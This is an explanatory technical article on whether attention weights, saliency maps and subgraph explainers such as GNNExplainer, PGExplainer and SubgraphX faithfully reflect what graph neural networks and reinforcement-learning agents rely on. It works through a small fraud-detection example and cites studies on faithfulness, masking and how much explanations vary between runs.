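# Do attention weights, saliency maps and subgraph explainers show what graph and reinforcement-learning models use?

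## The models, the three kinds of explanation, and what faithful means

Graph neural networks and reinforcement-learning agents are machine-learning models that people use for tasks such as spotting fraud in payment networks, predicting the properties of molecules and controlling robots. Both compute their outputs by arithmetic on a very large set of learned numbers, and neither comes with a readable account of why it produced a given output. Researchers therefore often explain a single decision by marking the part of the input that supposedly drove it, such as a handful of connections in a graph or a patch of the screen in a video game. These pictures are easy to read and often look sensible, but they can still be wrong about what the model used.

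### Graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. In a graph of a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each node has features, a list of numbers that describe it. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies nodes or whole graphs by repeatedly passing messages along the edges.

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme. In each layer of the network, every node v collects a message from each neighbour u and adds the messages up:

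mᵥ = Σ M(hᵥ, hᵤ, eᵤᵥ)

Here hᵥ and hᵤ are the lists of numbers that currently describe the two nodes, eᵤᵥ describes the edge between them, and the sum runs over all neighbours of v. The node then combines the total with its own list to get a new one:

new hᵥ = U(hᵥ, mᵥ)

Training sets the parameters of the functions M and U. Some networks average the messages instead of adding them. After the last layer, another function turns the final lists of all nodes into a prediction for the whole graph. To classify a single node, the network computes the prediction from that node's final list.

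Each layer carries information exactly one hop further, so a feature r hops away needs at least r layers to have any effect (*From Message-Passing to Linearized Graph Sequence Models*, 2026). A prediction about one node therefore depends only on the part of the graph within as many hops as the model has layers, so *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) builds its explanations from this part, which it calls the node's computation graph.

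Banks can use such a model to find money mules, customers who receive criminal funds and pass them on. Each of a mule's transfers may look ordinary. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, trained a GNN to find mules in five years of Indian retail-banking records. Every row of the database becomes a node, so accounts, transactions, payment counterparties and addresses are all nodes. The first of the network's three layers brings in an account's own transactions and address, the second adds the counterparties of those transactions and the other accounts at that address, and the third adds the wider activity around them. The network outputs the probability that the account is a mule, and a probability above 0.64 raises an alert.

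Ahmad and Deodhar tested the network on 14,110 accounts held out of training, 373 of them confirmed mules. It caught 337 of the mules and raised 68 false alarms, so 83.2% of its alerts were correct. LightGBM, a decision-tree method given summaries of each account's history but not the links between accounts, caught 222. The tree methods did as well or better in the first hundred alerts, and the graph's advantage appeared further down the queue. Ahmad and Deodhar think the difference most likely comes from shared identifiers, the activity reachable through them, and the order of events.

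The network has three layers, so an account's score can depend only on information within three hops. Two accounts that pay the same counterparty are four hops apart. Unless a shorter path joins them, the second account's own details cannot have influenced the first account's score, however suspicious they look to an investigator. This limit rules out some explanations, but it leaves too much information to explain a score. The median non-mule account in this dataset has 1,987 visible transactions, all one hop away. An analyst who receives an alert has a probability and a neighbourhood far too large to read.

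### Policies and value functions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the standard terms. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment returns a number, called the reward, and moves to a new state. Often the agent receives only partial information about the state, called an observation. The goal of training is to maximize the total reward over time.

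The policy is a function that maps what the agent observes to either a single action or a probability for each available action. A value function estimates future reward. The state-value function V(s) gives the total reward expected from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action-value function Q(s, a) gives the total expected if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks compute these functions. Actor-critic designs train a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) together.

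One such agent is Ace, a table tennis robot whose control system Sony AI built using reinforcement learning. Its policy turns fast visual measurements into paddle movements. A value function would estimate, from the same measurements, how well the agent is likely to do from that moment on. Walia (2026) reports in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* that Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against players from Japan's professional leagues.

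Anyone who explains an agent must therefore say which output they are explaining. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), which studies agents that play old video games, shows the actor's saliency map in blue and the critic's in red. A region of the screen can raise the reward the critic predicts without changing the action the actor chooses, so the critic's map is weak evidence about why the agent took a particular action.

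### Three ways of marking the input

Some GNNs compute attention weights, which look like a ready-made explanation. An attention weight is a learned number that sets how much one node's message counts when a neighbour combines its incoming messages. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced a layer that computes a score for each neighbour from the features of both nodes, rescales the scores to be positive and add up to 1, and uses them as weights in a sum. To explain a prediction, one marks the edges with the highest weights, which takes almost no extra computation because the network has already computed them. Veličković and colleagues suggested, by analogy with machine translation, that analysing the weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", but their benchmark comparisons measured only how well the network predicts.

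A second approach doesn't use attention weights, so it also works on networks that have none. It offers an explanatory subgraph, a small set of nodes or edges, as the reason for a GNN's prediction. GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, is a post-hoc explainer, meaning it runs after training and leaves the model unchanged. It searches the computation graph for a small subgraph on which the network still gives the original prediction a high probability. In their imaginary example, a GNN predicts that a person in a social network will take up basketball, and the subgraph consists of that person's friends who like ball games.

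The saliency map came to both fields from image recognition. It gives each part of the input a score for how strongly the output responds when that part changes. The basic version uses the gradient. If S is the output and xᵢ is one number in the input, then

saliency of xᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

which is the absolute value of the derivative of the output with respect to that input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arrived at it by way of a simpler model. If an image's score were a weighted sum of its pixels, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but close to any given image a weighted sum approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives. One backward pass through the network yields all of them. In a GNN, xᵢ can be a node feature or the strength of an edge.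 In an agent, xᵢ can be a pixel of the screen and S the probability of the chosen action, or the value of the state.

The derivative describes only the effect of very small changes. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that gradients measure sensitivity, which is an inaccurate guide to importance. They also describe saturation, where a score that has reached its ceiling barely moves when any one input changes a little, so the derivative can be close to zero even for the input that pushed the score up. Derivatives are also harder to interpret for edges, because a payment link is either present or absent, while the derivative describes the effect of weakening it slightly.

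### Faithfulness and plausibility

All three methods will produce a picture for any prediction, so the existence of a picture is no evidence that it shows what the model used. The usual terms for judging these pictures come from research on language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), plausibility means being convincing regardless of whether the explanation is faithful or the model was correct.

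Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, it does more harm the more convincing it is, because the judge has less reason to question it.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing faithfulness by asking experts whether the marked part is the right one, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they reject comparing explanations with answers that people have marked in advance. Such answers record what the model ought to use. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation of the mistake may look wrong, and a test based on human expectation would penalize it.

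High accuracy doesn't show which signal a model used, even if it suggests that the model picked up something real that experts know to matter. The mule detector is an example. According to Ahmad and Deodhar, mules differ from other customers both in the counterparties and addresses they share and in the rhythm of their activity over time. A network might do well using either signal or a mixture of the two. An expert would accept an explanation that named either one, and the network's accuracy would not settle which it had used for a particular account.

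Explanations that help people make better decisions also aren't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the highlighted words more than the highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The highlights are useful, but by construction they have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Usefulness to people is worth measuring, but in separate experiments.

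Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map of important inputs as a claim about the model. An experimenter can test that claim by changing the input as the explanation directs and observing the output. Erasing the parts marked as important should change the output (the idea behind necessity), and erasing everything else should leave it much the same (sufficiency). For an agent, the experimenter alters the marked object on the screen and checks whether the action changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*, measure faithfulness for GNNs. They perturb the graph slightly many times, use the explanation to predict how much the output will change each time, and average the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. A lower average means a more faithful explanation.

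The main attraction of such a test is that it doesn't depend on human opinion, but it still rests on assumptions. Erasing part of an input may produce something unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model's response may then mean little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses the 2020 definition, treats every available test as a proxy because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and notes that the conclusions can vary between tasks and between models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two differ. They recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, instead of simply labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

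They also identify an assumption specific to importance maps, that each part of the input contributes independently of the others. They do not endorse this assumption, and it can fail even in a very small case.

### A running example

In an example payment network, accounts are nodes and transactions are edges. *Grad* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar layout to detect fraud in WeChat Pay data. Account T has three neighbours, A, B and C. A model gives T a fraud score of 0.9 if T is linked to A, B or both, and 0.1 if it is linked to neither. The link to C makes no difference. All three links exist, so the score is 0.9.

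Real models never come with their rule written out like this, but here we can check any explanation directly against it. If investigators have long suspected C, they will find an explanation that marks the link to C convincing, even though it is unfaithful. Whether T committed fraud doesn't affect whether the explanation is faithful.

It is harder to decide what the explanation should mark. It could mark A alone, since that link is enough for a score of 0.9, but the same is true of B. Marking both includes everything that matters to the score, but a reader then can't tell whether the model needs both edges or only one. The full answer is "A or B", and marking edges can't express the "or". Any method that returns a subgraph, a weight for each edge or a saliency score therefore gives an incomplete answer, and whoever designs a test of faithfulness has to decide which incomplete answers to accept.

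## How GNNExplainer and its successors choose a subgraph

GNNExplainer (2019) explains a GNN's prediction by looking for the small subgraph that is most informative about it. According to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), this is still the dominant approach. Many later explainers keep the same goal but change how they search for the subgraph, so the original method is worth following step by step.

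### The objective

The search starts from the target node's computation graph, which in the running example is account T, its neighbours A, B and C, and the three links. Ying and colleagues then look for a small subgraph G_S, with node features X_S, that maximizes

MI = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S)

MI stands for mutual information, Y is the label, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. Entropy is zero when the model gives one label a probability of 1, and it is largest when all labels are equally likely. The second term is the entropy that remains when the model receives only the subgraph and its features. The first term doesn't depend on the subgraph, so maximizing MI means finding the subgraph that makes the prediction least uncertain. K_M limits the subgraph's size.

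Taken literally, this objective is flawed because entropy measures how certain the model is, regardless of which label it is certain about. In the running example, the model puts the probability of fraud at 0.9 given only the link to A and at 0.1 given only the link to C, but the entropy is 0.33 in both cases (using natural logarithms). A subgraph with neither A nor B would therefore score as well as one that includes them.

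The version that Ying and colleagues actually run avoids the problem. It replaces the entropy with

loss = −log P(ŷ | G_S)

where ŷ is the label the model originally predicted. The loss is 0.11 for the link to A and 2.30 for the link to C, so the search now prefers A.

This tests sufficiency, as *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) points out, but not necessity.

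### A trainable mask

Trying every subgraph is out of the question. A graph with M edges has 2 to the power M subsets of edges. For the median non-mule account in the Indian bank data, with its 1,987 transactions, that number has about 600 digits. GNNExplainer therefore replaces the yes-or-no choice for each edge with a number that it can adjust gradually:

1. It assigns every edge in the computation graph a starting number and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). These values form the mask.
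2. It multiplies each edge by its mask value and runs the trained GNN on the result. An edge with a mask value of 0.3 counts for 30% of a normal edge.
3. It computes the loss and adds penalties for large or indecisive masks.
4. It calculates how the total would change with each mask value and adjusts the mask to lower it. The GNN's own parameters stay fixed. Ying and colleagues repeat this for 100 to 300 rounds.
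5. It discards the edges with low mask values and returns the rest.

The size penalty grows with the sum of the mask, so keeping an edge costs something unless it lowers the loss. The other penalty is again an entropy, this time of each mask value m:

−m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m)

It is zero when m is 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5, so it pushes every edge towards a clear yes or no.

GNNExplainer can train a second mask over node features at the same time. It replaces unselected features with values sampled from the data, because setting them to zero would be misleading where zero is itself informative. A feature counts as important if replacing it this way lowers the probability of the original label.

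The mathematical argument for the edge mask is not rigorous. Ying and colleagues treat each mask value as the probability that the edge belongs to the subgraph, independently of all other edges. Running the model once on the averaged graph then gives an upper limit on the average entropy over random subgraphs, but only if the model's output satisfies a convexity condition. They acknowledge that neural networks do not satisfy it, and justify the method by finding in experiments that, with the penalties in place, the search often ends at a good explanation.

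The last step requires choosing the explanation's size. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of size K_M or larger, and for node predictions they keep only the connected piece that contains the target. On synthetic graphs they set K_M to the size of the correct answer, but an investigator with a real alert doesn't know the correct answer. On real data they set K_M to 10.

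Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on four synthetic graphs with planted patterns, where it identified the planted edges 17.1% more accurately on average than attention weights and gradients did. On real data, they inspected pictures of the explanations. In a set of 2,000 Reddit threads, for instance, the explanations for question-and-answer threads showed two or three users connected to many others. The researchers found this sensible because a few experts tend to answer most of the questions in such threads.

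### PGExplainer and SubgraphX

GNNExplainer trains a new mask for every prediction, which is slow when there are thousands to explain. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, a single small network that scores the edges for all of them. For each edge, it takes the lists of numbers that the GNN has computed for the two endpoints. If the task is to classify a node, it also takes the list for that node. It outputs a score ω, and during training it turns the score into a mask value by adding noise:

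mask value = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω)/τ)

Here ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature pushes the mask value closer to 0 or 1, so the GNN mostly receives edges that are almost absent or almost fully present. The probability that the value approaches 1 is σ(ω). Training reduces the same kind of loss as in GNNExplainer, averaged over many random masks and predictions.

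Once trained, PGExplainer needs only one pass over the edges to explain a new prediction. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer and better at ranking planted edges. But PGExplainer scores only edges. It also needs access to the GNN's internal values, so Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *Zorro*, don't class it as a black-box method.

Both methods score edges and then assemble a subgraph. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) object that the highest-scoring edges may not connect, and that the importance of a subgraph does not follow from the importance of its parts. Their method, SubgraphX, scores whole connected subgraphs. It starts from the full graph and removes one node at a time, keeping the largest piece if the graph splits, until the subgraph is small enough.

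SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore the tree of possible removal sequences. The search favours removals that have scored well so far but also tries ones it has rarely tried. Yuan and colleagues run 20 rounds, after which SubgraphX returns the highest-scoring small subgraph it has found.

The score is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. SubgraphX treats the candidate subgraph as one player and each surrounding node within the GNN's reach as another. It draws a random set S of the surrounding nodes, runs the model f on S with and without the candidate, and takes the difference:

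Shapley value ≈ average of [f(S and candidate) − f(S)]

Yuan and colleagues average 100 such draws. They leave a node out by setting its features to zero, but they keep its edges because GNNs are very sensitive to changes in structure.

The running example shows what difference this makes. Suppose that blanking a neighbour's features affects T's fraud score exactly as cutting its link would. T itself is always present. The possible explanations then compare as follows:

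| Neighbours kept | Fraud score | GNNExplainer's loss, before penalties | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.8 |

A raises the score by 0.8 when B is absent, which happens in half the draws, and by nothing when B is present, so A's value is 0.4. A and B together always raise the score by 0.8, so SubgraphX will choose both if the size limit allows two neighbours.

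GNNExplainer's loss is the same for every row that includes A or B, so the size penalty determines the choice, and it is lowest for a single link. If K_M forces the method to return two links and A is fully kept, the loss is the same whether the second link is B or C. The explanation could then include C, the account that investigators already suspect.

SubgraphX is slower than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Yuan and colleagues timed all three on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each. SubgraphX took 77.8 seconds per molecule, GNNExplainer took 16.2, and PGExplainer took 0.02 after 362 seconds of training. Removing the subgraph that SubgraphX chose changed the model's output by 0.55 on average, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. These fidelity scores have problems of their own, but the gap is large.

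The three papers also judge explainers by pictures of molecules, but they disagree about which parts an explainer should mark. Each uses a version of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. Ying and colleagues credit GNNExplainer with marking a carbon ring along with the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues count the ring against GNNExplainer, because rings are just as common in molecules that don't cause mutations. Yuan and colleagues count the ring as a success for SubgraphX. All three groups appeal to chemistry, so their comparisons test plausibility rather than faithfulness to the model.

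### When several subgraphs are equally good

If an explanation may name only one link in the running example, all three methods have to break a tie between A and B. In GNNExplainer, the starting values of the mask can decide which link is named. In SubgraphX, the random draws decide it. With 100 draws, each estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.04, so either link may score higher. PGExplainer gives A and B the same score if the GNN has computed identical numbers for the two accounts, and it then has to choose between them some other way.

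Such ties also occur in trained networks. Funke and colleagues found predictions with several valid explanations that do not overlap, because the same information reaches the node from separate parts of the graph.

Symmetry is another cause. If two accounts can swap places without changing anything in the graph or its features, a GNN cannot treat them differently. *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) traces the problem to the reporting step, where an explainer keeps only the k highest-scoring edges, so training the model better would not help.

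GNNExplainer's own penalties add to the problem. Suppose the network responds to the sum of the mask values on links A and B, and a sum of 1 is enough for the full score. Then a mask with 0.5 on each link has the same prediction loss and size as a mask with 1 on A and 0 on B. The even split is more informative because it treats the links alike, but the entropy penalty, which makes the picture easy to read, rules it out and forces an arbitrary choice between A and B.

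Treating the mask values as independent probabilities doesn't help either, because independent probabilities can't represent "exactly one of the two." If A and B each have a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the random subgraphs contain neither, and the score for those subgraphs drops to 0.1.

Removing edges instead of keeping them leads to a different error. In motivating PGExplainer, Luo and colleagues suggest that an edge is important if removing it changes the prediction dramatically, and can count as irrelevant otherwise. In the running example, removing either A or B alone changes nothing because the other remains. By this rule all three links are irrelevant, although the score depends entirely on A and B.

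*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this kind of joint effect. Its example is the nitro group in a molecule, whose bonds matter far more together than the sum of their separate effects. The paper's method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into clusters and measures how much the output drops when it removes a whole cluster. If A and B fell into one cluster, removing it would lower the score by 0.8 and reveal their joint effect. But SeeExplainer forms the clusters from the number and density of links, without using the model, so whether it groups A and B together does not depend on how the model uses them.

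Some reasons don't correspond to any subgraph. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product because it is popular. The reason is the product's total number of buyers, which no small selection of them can show. Similarly, a street may be congested because it is the only connection between two halves of a city, which depends on the whole map. A subgraph explainer will still return a handful of edges in these cases.

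### Inputs the model never saw in training

While GNNExplainer trains its mask, the GNN receives graphs with edges at 30% or 50% strength. A model trained on payments has never processed a fractional edge, so its training didn't determine how it should respond to one. The entropy penalty eventually pushes the mask values towards 0 and 1, but by then the model's responses to fractional edges have already influenced which values rise and which fall.

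Ying and colleagues criticize saliency maps on similar grounds. They argue that when inputs are either 0 or 1, a derivative can be very large but only over a tiny interval, which makes it a poor guide. GNNExplainer follows derivatives through the same fractional edges over hundreds of steps. This makes it less dependent on any single point, but the objection still applies. The procedure also never runs the model on the final subgraph after thresholding. Doing so would take one extra pass and at least show whether the prediction stays the same.

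Erasing information completely can mislead too. Funke and colleagues describe a model that adds up one feature from each of four nodes and predicts class 1 if the total is zero or more. If the test replaces everything outside the explanation with zeros, an explanation that selects nothing passes, because the total is then zero and the model still predicts class 1. Their method, Zorro, fills the unselected features with random values instead and looks for a small selection that preserves the prediction across many such fillings. It also makes yes-or-no selections instead of using fractional masks. But the tie in the running example would remain, because either A or B alone keeps the score at 0.9 whatever happens to the other links.

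Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) challenge masking most directly in *NICE*. To test whether the trouble comes from poor explanations or from masking itself, they took graphs with known correct explanations and masked everything else. The GNN's internal representation of the graph still moved away from the original. They argue that masking both removes the information in a message and reduces the total volume of messages below what the network was trained on. They call the second effect scale drift.

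If one edge carries half of the total squared message length in a layer and its mask value is 0.5, the squared length of its message falls to a quarter, and the layer's total falls to 62.5% of its original value. If the same edge carries at least half of the total in each of three layers, the three ratios multiply to at most about 24%. A change in the prediction may then be due to the weaker signal, even if the missing information didn't matter.

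NICE replaces deletion with noise. If m is the message along an edge and n is a random vector of the same length, the GNN receives

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · n

where ρ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the original message). The expected squared length is the same for every ρ, so information disappears while the volume stays constant on average. NICE searches for a compact set of ρ values that restores the original prediction. It penalizes sets whose results vary a lot between random draws, and it then calculates how much each edge contributed to the restoration. Across eight benchmarks with known answers, Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.57% over the best competing method in ranking the correct edges.

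The experiment with correct explanations is good evidence that masking distorts the model's computation. Using noise partly fixes this, but a message pointing in a random direction still resembles those in the training data only in length.

### How much explanations vary

An explanation that changes when someone reruns the software is hard to trust. In *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026) examined how much GNNExplainer's results vary on a deliberately simple problem. They generated 300-node random graphs of two kinds. Erdős–Rényi graphs link nodes at random, so most nodes have a similar number of links. Barabási–Albert graphs grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs. The textbook difference between the two is therefore degree, the number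 of links per node.

Every node came with four features:

- its degree
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of its neighbours that have links to each other
- its core number, the largest k for which the node belongs to a group whose members all have at least k links within the group

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov trained three types of GNN, each with one to four layers. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) weight neighbours by a fixed formula, graph attention networks (GATs) learn the weights, and graph isomorphism networks (GINs) add up the neighbours' features and pass the sum through a small neural network. Every model classified 100% of the graphs correctly. GNNExplainer's feature mask then gave each feature an importance between 0 and 1.

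Degree did not dominate, and in the GCNs it generally ranked below neighbour degree and core number. The ranking shifted with the type of network and the number of layers. Changing the random seed, or reducing each node's internal representation to 16 numbers, also changed the importances. Only the clustering coefficient's importance was consistent, and it was always low.

Results varied even more on a harder task, although accuracy was again 100%. The models had to distinguish three levels of random rewiring in copies of real networks, including the Internet and US airport connections, with 100 copies per level.

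These results rule out general statements such as "GNNs recognize these graphs by their degree", but they are weaker evidence against GNNExplainer itself. A new seed also produces a new model, and two models can both reach 100% in different ways, in which case faithful explanations should differ. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov note that either the explainer or the models could cause the variation, but their design can't separate the two.

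Their expectation about degree is also debatable. In a standard Barabási–Albert graph where each new node brings three links, nearly every node has a core number of three, while in an Erdős–Rényi graph the core numbers vary. A model could separate the two classes by core number alone, and if it did, an explanation that ranked core number first would be correct.

Other measurements suggest that much of the variation comes from the model. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), GNNExplainer's stability on node classification is 0.97 for features and 0.96 for edges, close to the 1.00 of gradient methods, which have no random starting point. *GRAFT* (2026) selects important features for a whole model, and the overlap between the features selected with two different seeds varies widely with the model and the data. This overlap, the number of features selected with both seeds divided by the number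 selected with either, was 0.90 for a GCN on Cora and 0.11 for a GAT on CiteSeer, both citation networks.

Earlier evaluations often used one trained GNN and varied only the explainer's seed. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains both the GNN and the explainer with ten seeds, because the GNN's robustness varied substantially between seeds. Running both experiments would show how much of the variation comes from the explainer.

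*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (Li, Geisler and colleagues, 2025) shows that small changes to a graph can also produce drastically different explanations while the prediction stays the same.

One response is to report how uncertain an explanation is. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of GNNs for brain networks, calls for a probability distribution over masks instead of a single mask, especially before explanations are used to plan brain surgery. *QGraphLIME* (2025), an explainer for GNNs that run on quantum computers, does something similar. It fits many simple models to randomly altered copies of the graph and reports how often each node or edge ranks among the top k, along with the spread of its scores.

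Such estimates are themselves imprecise. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) presents a method that lets users set how much each quality measure counts. It reports the spread between seeds but notes that three seeds give only the order of magnitude of that spread.

In the running example, repeated runs that each name one link might pick A half the time and B the other half. Reporting that each link has a 50% chance of being in the explanation shows that the choice was arbitrary. But the figures would be the same whether either link was enough on its own or the model needed both and the explainer picked one at random. Running the model on each link alone distinguishes these cases. Here the score stays at 0.9 both times, so either link is enough.

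## What attention weights in a graph network do and do not show

GNNExplainer searches for a mask, and different runs can find different masks. Attention weights need no search, and running the same network again on the same input gives the same weights. They are also part of the model's computation, so a high weight on an edge is a fact about the model. However, the rest of the layer and the layers after it also affect how much the prediction depends on that edge.

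### How the layer computes its weights

The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković and colleagues updates a node v in three steps. First it computes a score for each neighbour u, and for v itself:

sᵥᵤ = LeakyReLU(a · [W hᵥ, W hᵤ])

Here W is a learned matrix, a is a learned list of numbers, and the brackets join two lists end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

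αᵥᵤ = exp(sᵥᵤ) / Σ exp(sᵥₖ)

where the sum runs over every neighbour k and v itself. Finally the layer adds up the messages W hᵤ, each multiplied by its weight, and passes the total through another simple function. Most versions run several copies of this procedure side by side, called heads, each with its own W and a.

Such a layer can implement the rule in the running example, where account T scores 0.9 if it is linked to A, B or both. Suppose the messages from A and B carry a fraud signal of 1, the messages from C and T carry 0, and the attention scores are 5 for A and B and 0 for C and T. The weights are then 0.497 each for A and B and 0.003 each for C and T, and a signal of 0.993 reaches T. If we cut the link to A, B's weight rises to 0.987 and the signal is also 0.987. If we cut both links, the signal is 0. A later layer only has to map a signal near 1 to a score of 0.9 and a signal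 of 0 to 0.1.

The attention weights work well here. They are high and similar for A and B and negligible for C, regardless of what investigators suspect. But although A receives nearly half of all the attention, cutting its link changes almost nothing, because B then receives A's share.

### What GATv2 changes

One would expect the weight on an edge to depend on both of its ends, so that an account attends to the neighbours relevant to it in particular. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved that a GAT layer can't do this. If we split a into two halves, the score becomes

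sᵥᵤ = LeakyReLU(a₁ · W hᵥ + a₂ · W hᵤ)

For a given node v, the first term is the same for every neighbour. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the ranking of the neighbours depends only on the second term, which doesn't involve v. If one GAT head gives C more weight than A at account T, it does so at every other account linked to both. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

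The target node can still change how even the weights are, but not their order. Suppose the second term is 2 for one neighbour and 1 for another. With a first term of 1, the scores are 3 and 2, and the weights (for these two alone) are 0.73 and 0.27. With a first term of −3, LeakyReLU turns the sums −1 and −2 into −0.2 and −0.4, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45.

GATv2, the fix that Brody and colleagues propose, moves a outside the nonlinear function:

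sᵥᵤ = a · LeakyReLU(W [hᵥ, hᵤ])

In GATv2, the two ends of an edge can interact, so each node can rank its neighbours differently. To show the difference, Brody and colleagues built a lookup task. One row of nodes holds letters paired with numbers, a second row holds only letters, and the network must predict the number paired with each letter in the second row. Each node in the second row therefore needs to attend to a different node in the first. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data, and one with eight heads fitted it but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both with one head.

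A high GAT weight means that the head ranks that neighbour highly for every account. It is not evidence of a special relationship between T and A, even though a picture of T with one thick line to A suggests one.

### From a weight to an attribution

An attribution says how much an input contributed to the output. Several things separate it from an attention weight.

The weights add up to 1 within each neighbourhood, so their size depends on how many neighbours there are. If an attention layer combined a typical account in the Indian bank data with its nearly 2,000 transactions, the average weight would be about 0.0005. A transaction node linked to one account and one counterparty has an average weight of 0.33. Marking the highest weights in the whole graph will therefore mostly highlight edges into nodes with few neighbours.

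A weight also multiplies a message, and messages differ in size. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), a study of language models, therefore measures the length of the weighted message instead of the weight alone. By this measure, a message of length 2 with a weight of 0.1 ranks above a message of length 0.1 with a weight of 0.9, since the products are 0.2 and 0.09.

Attention weights are never negative, so they don't distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) notes this limitation and adds a gradient-based method to find whether a feature pushes a prediction up or down. In the payment network, a link to a long-standing employer might get a high weight because it lowers the fraud score, and an analyst who sees only the weight could mistake the employer for an accomplice.

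How much a message matters also depends on what replaces it. If the softmax drops neighbour u and rescales the other weights, the sum arriving at v changes by

αᵥᵤ × (u's message − weighted average of the other messages)

So a small weight limits an edge's effect unless the message is unusually large, but an edge with a large weight can also have little effect. In the running example, the bracketed term is nearly zero for A because B sends the same message.

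Stacking layers adds two more complications. After the first layer, A's list of numbers already includes information from its neighbours, including T, so a second-layer weight on A applies to this mixture, not to A's own features alone. A high weight in an early layer can also be followed by a low one later. If information crosses an edge with a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and then an edge with a weight of 0.25, only 0.225 of it arrives.

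### The dispute over attention in language models

In 2019, language-model researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in both directions and then use attention to combine the words. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

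Attention weights did not reliably match other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights did not reliably change the output. On a set of film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was about 0.1. Correlations between attention and the effect of deleting each word were similarly modest. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights that did not change the output. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on the word "waste", and moving the attention to "was" gave the same output, 0.01.

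Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights are weaker evidence than they seem. Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that normally computes them, so no trained model had produced them. Finding another possible explanation also doesn't show that the original is wrong. In the running example, a model that attends only to A and one that attends only to B both give 0.9, and the weights could be faithful in each.

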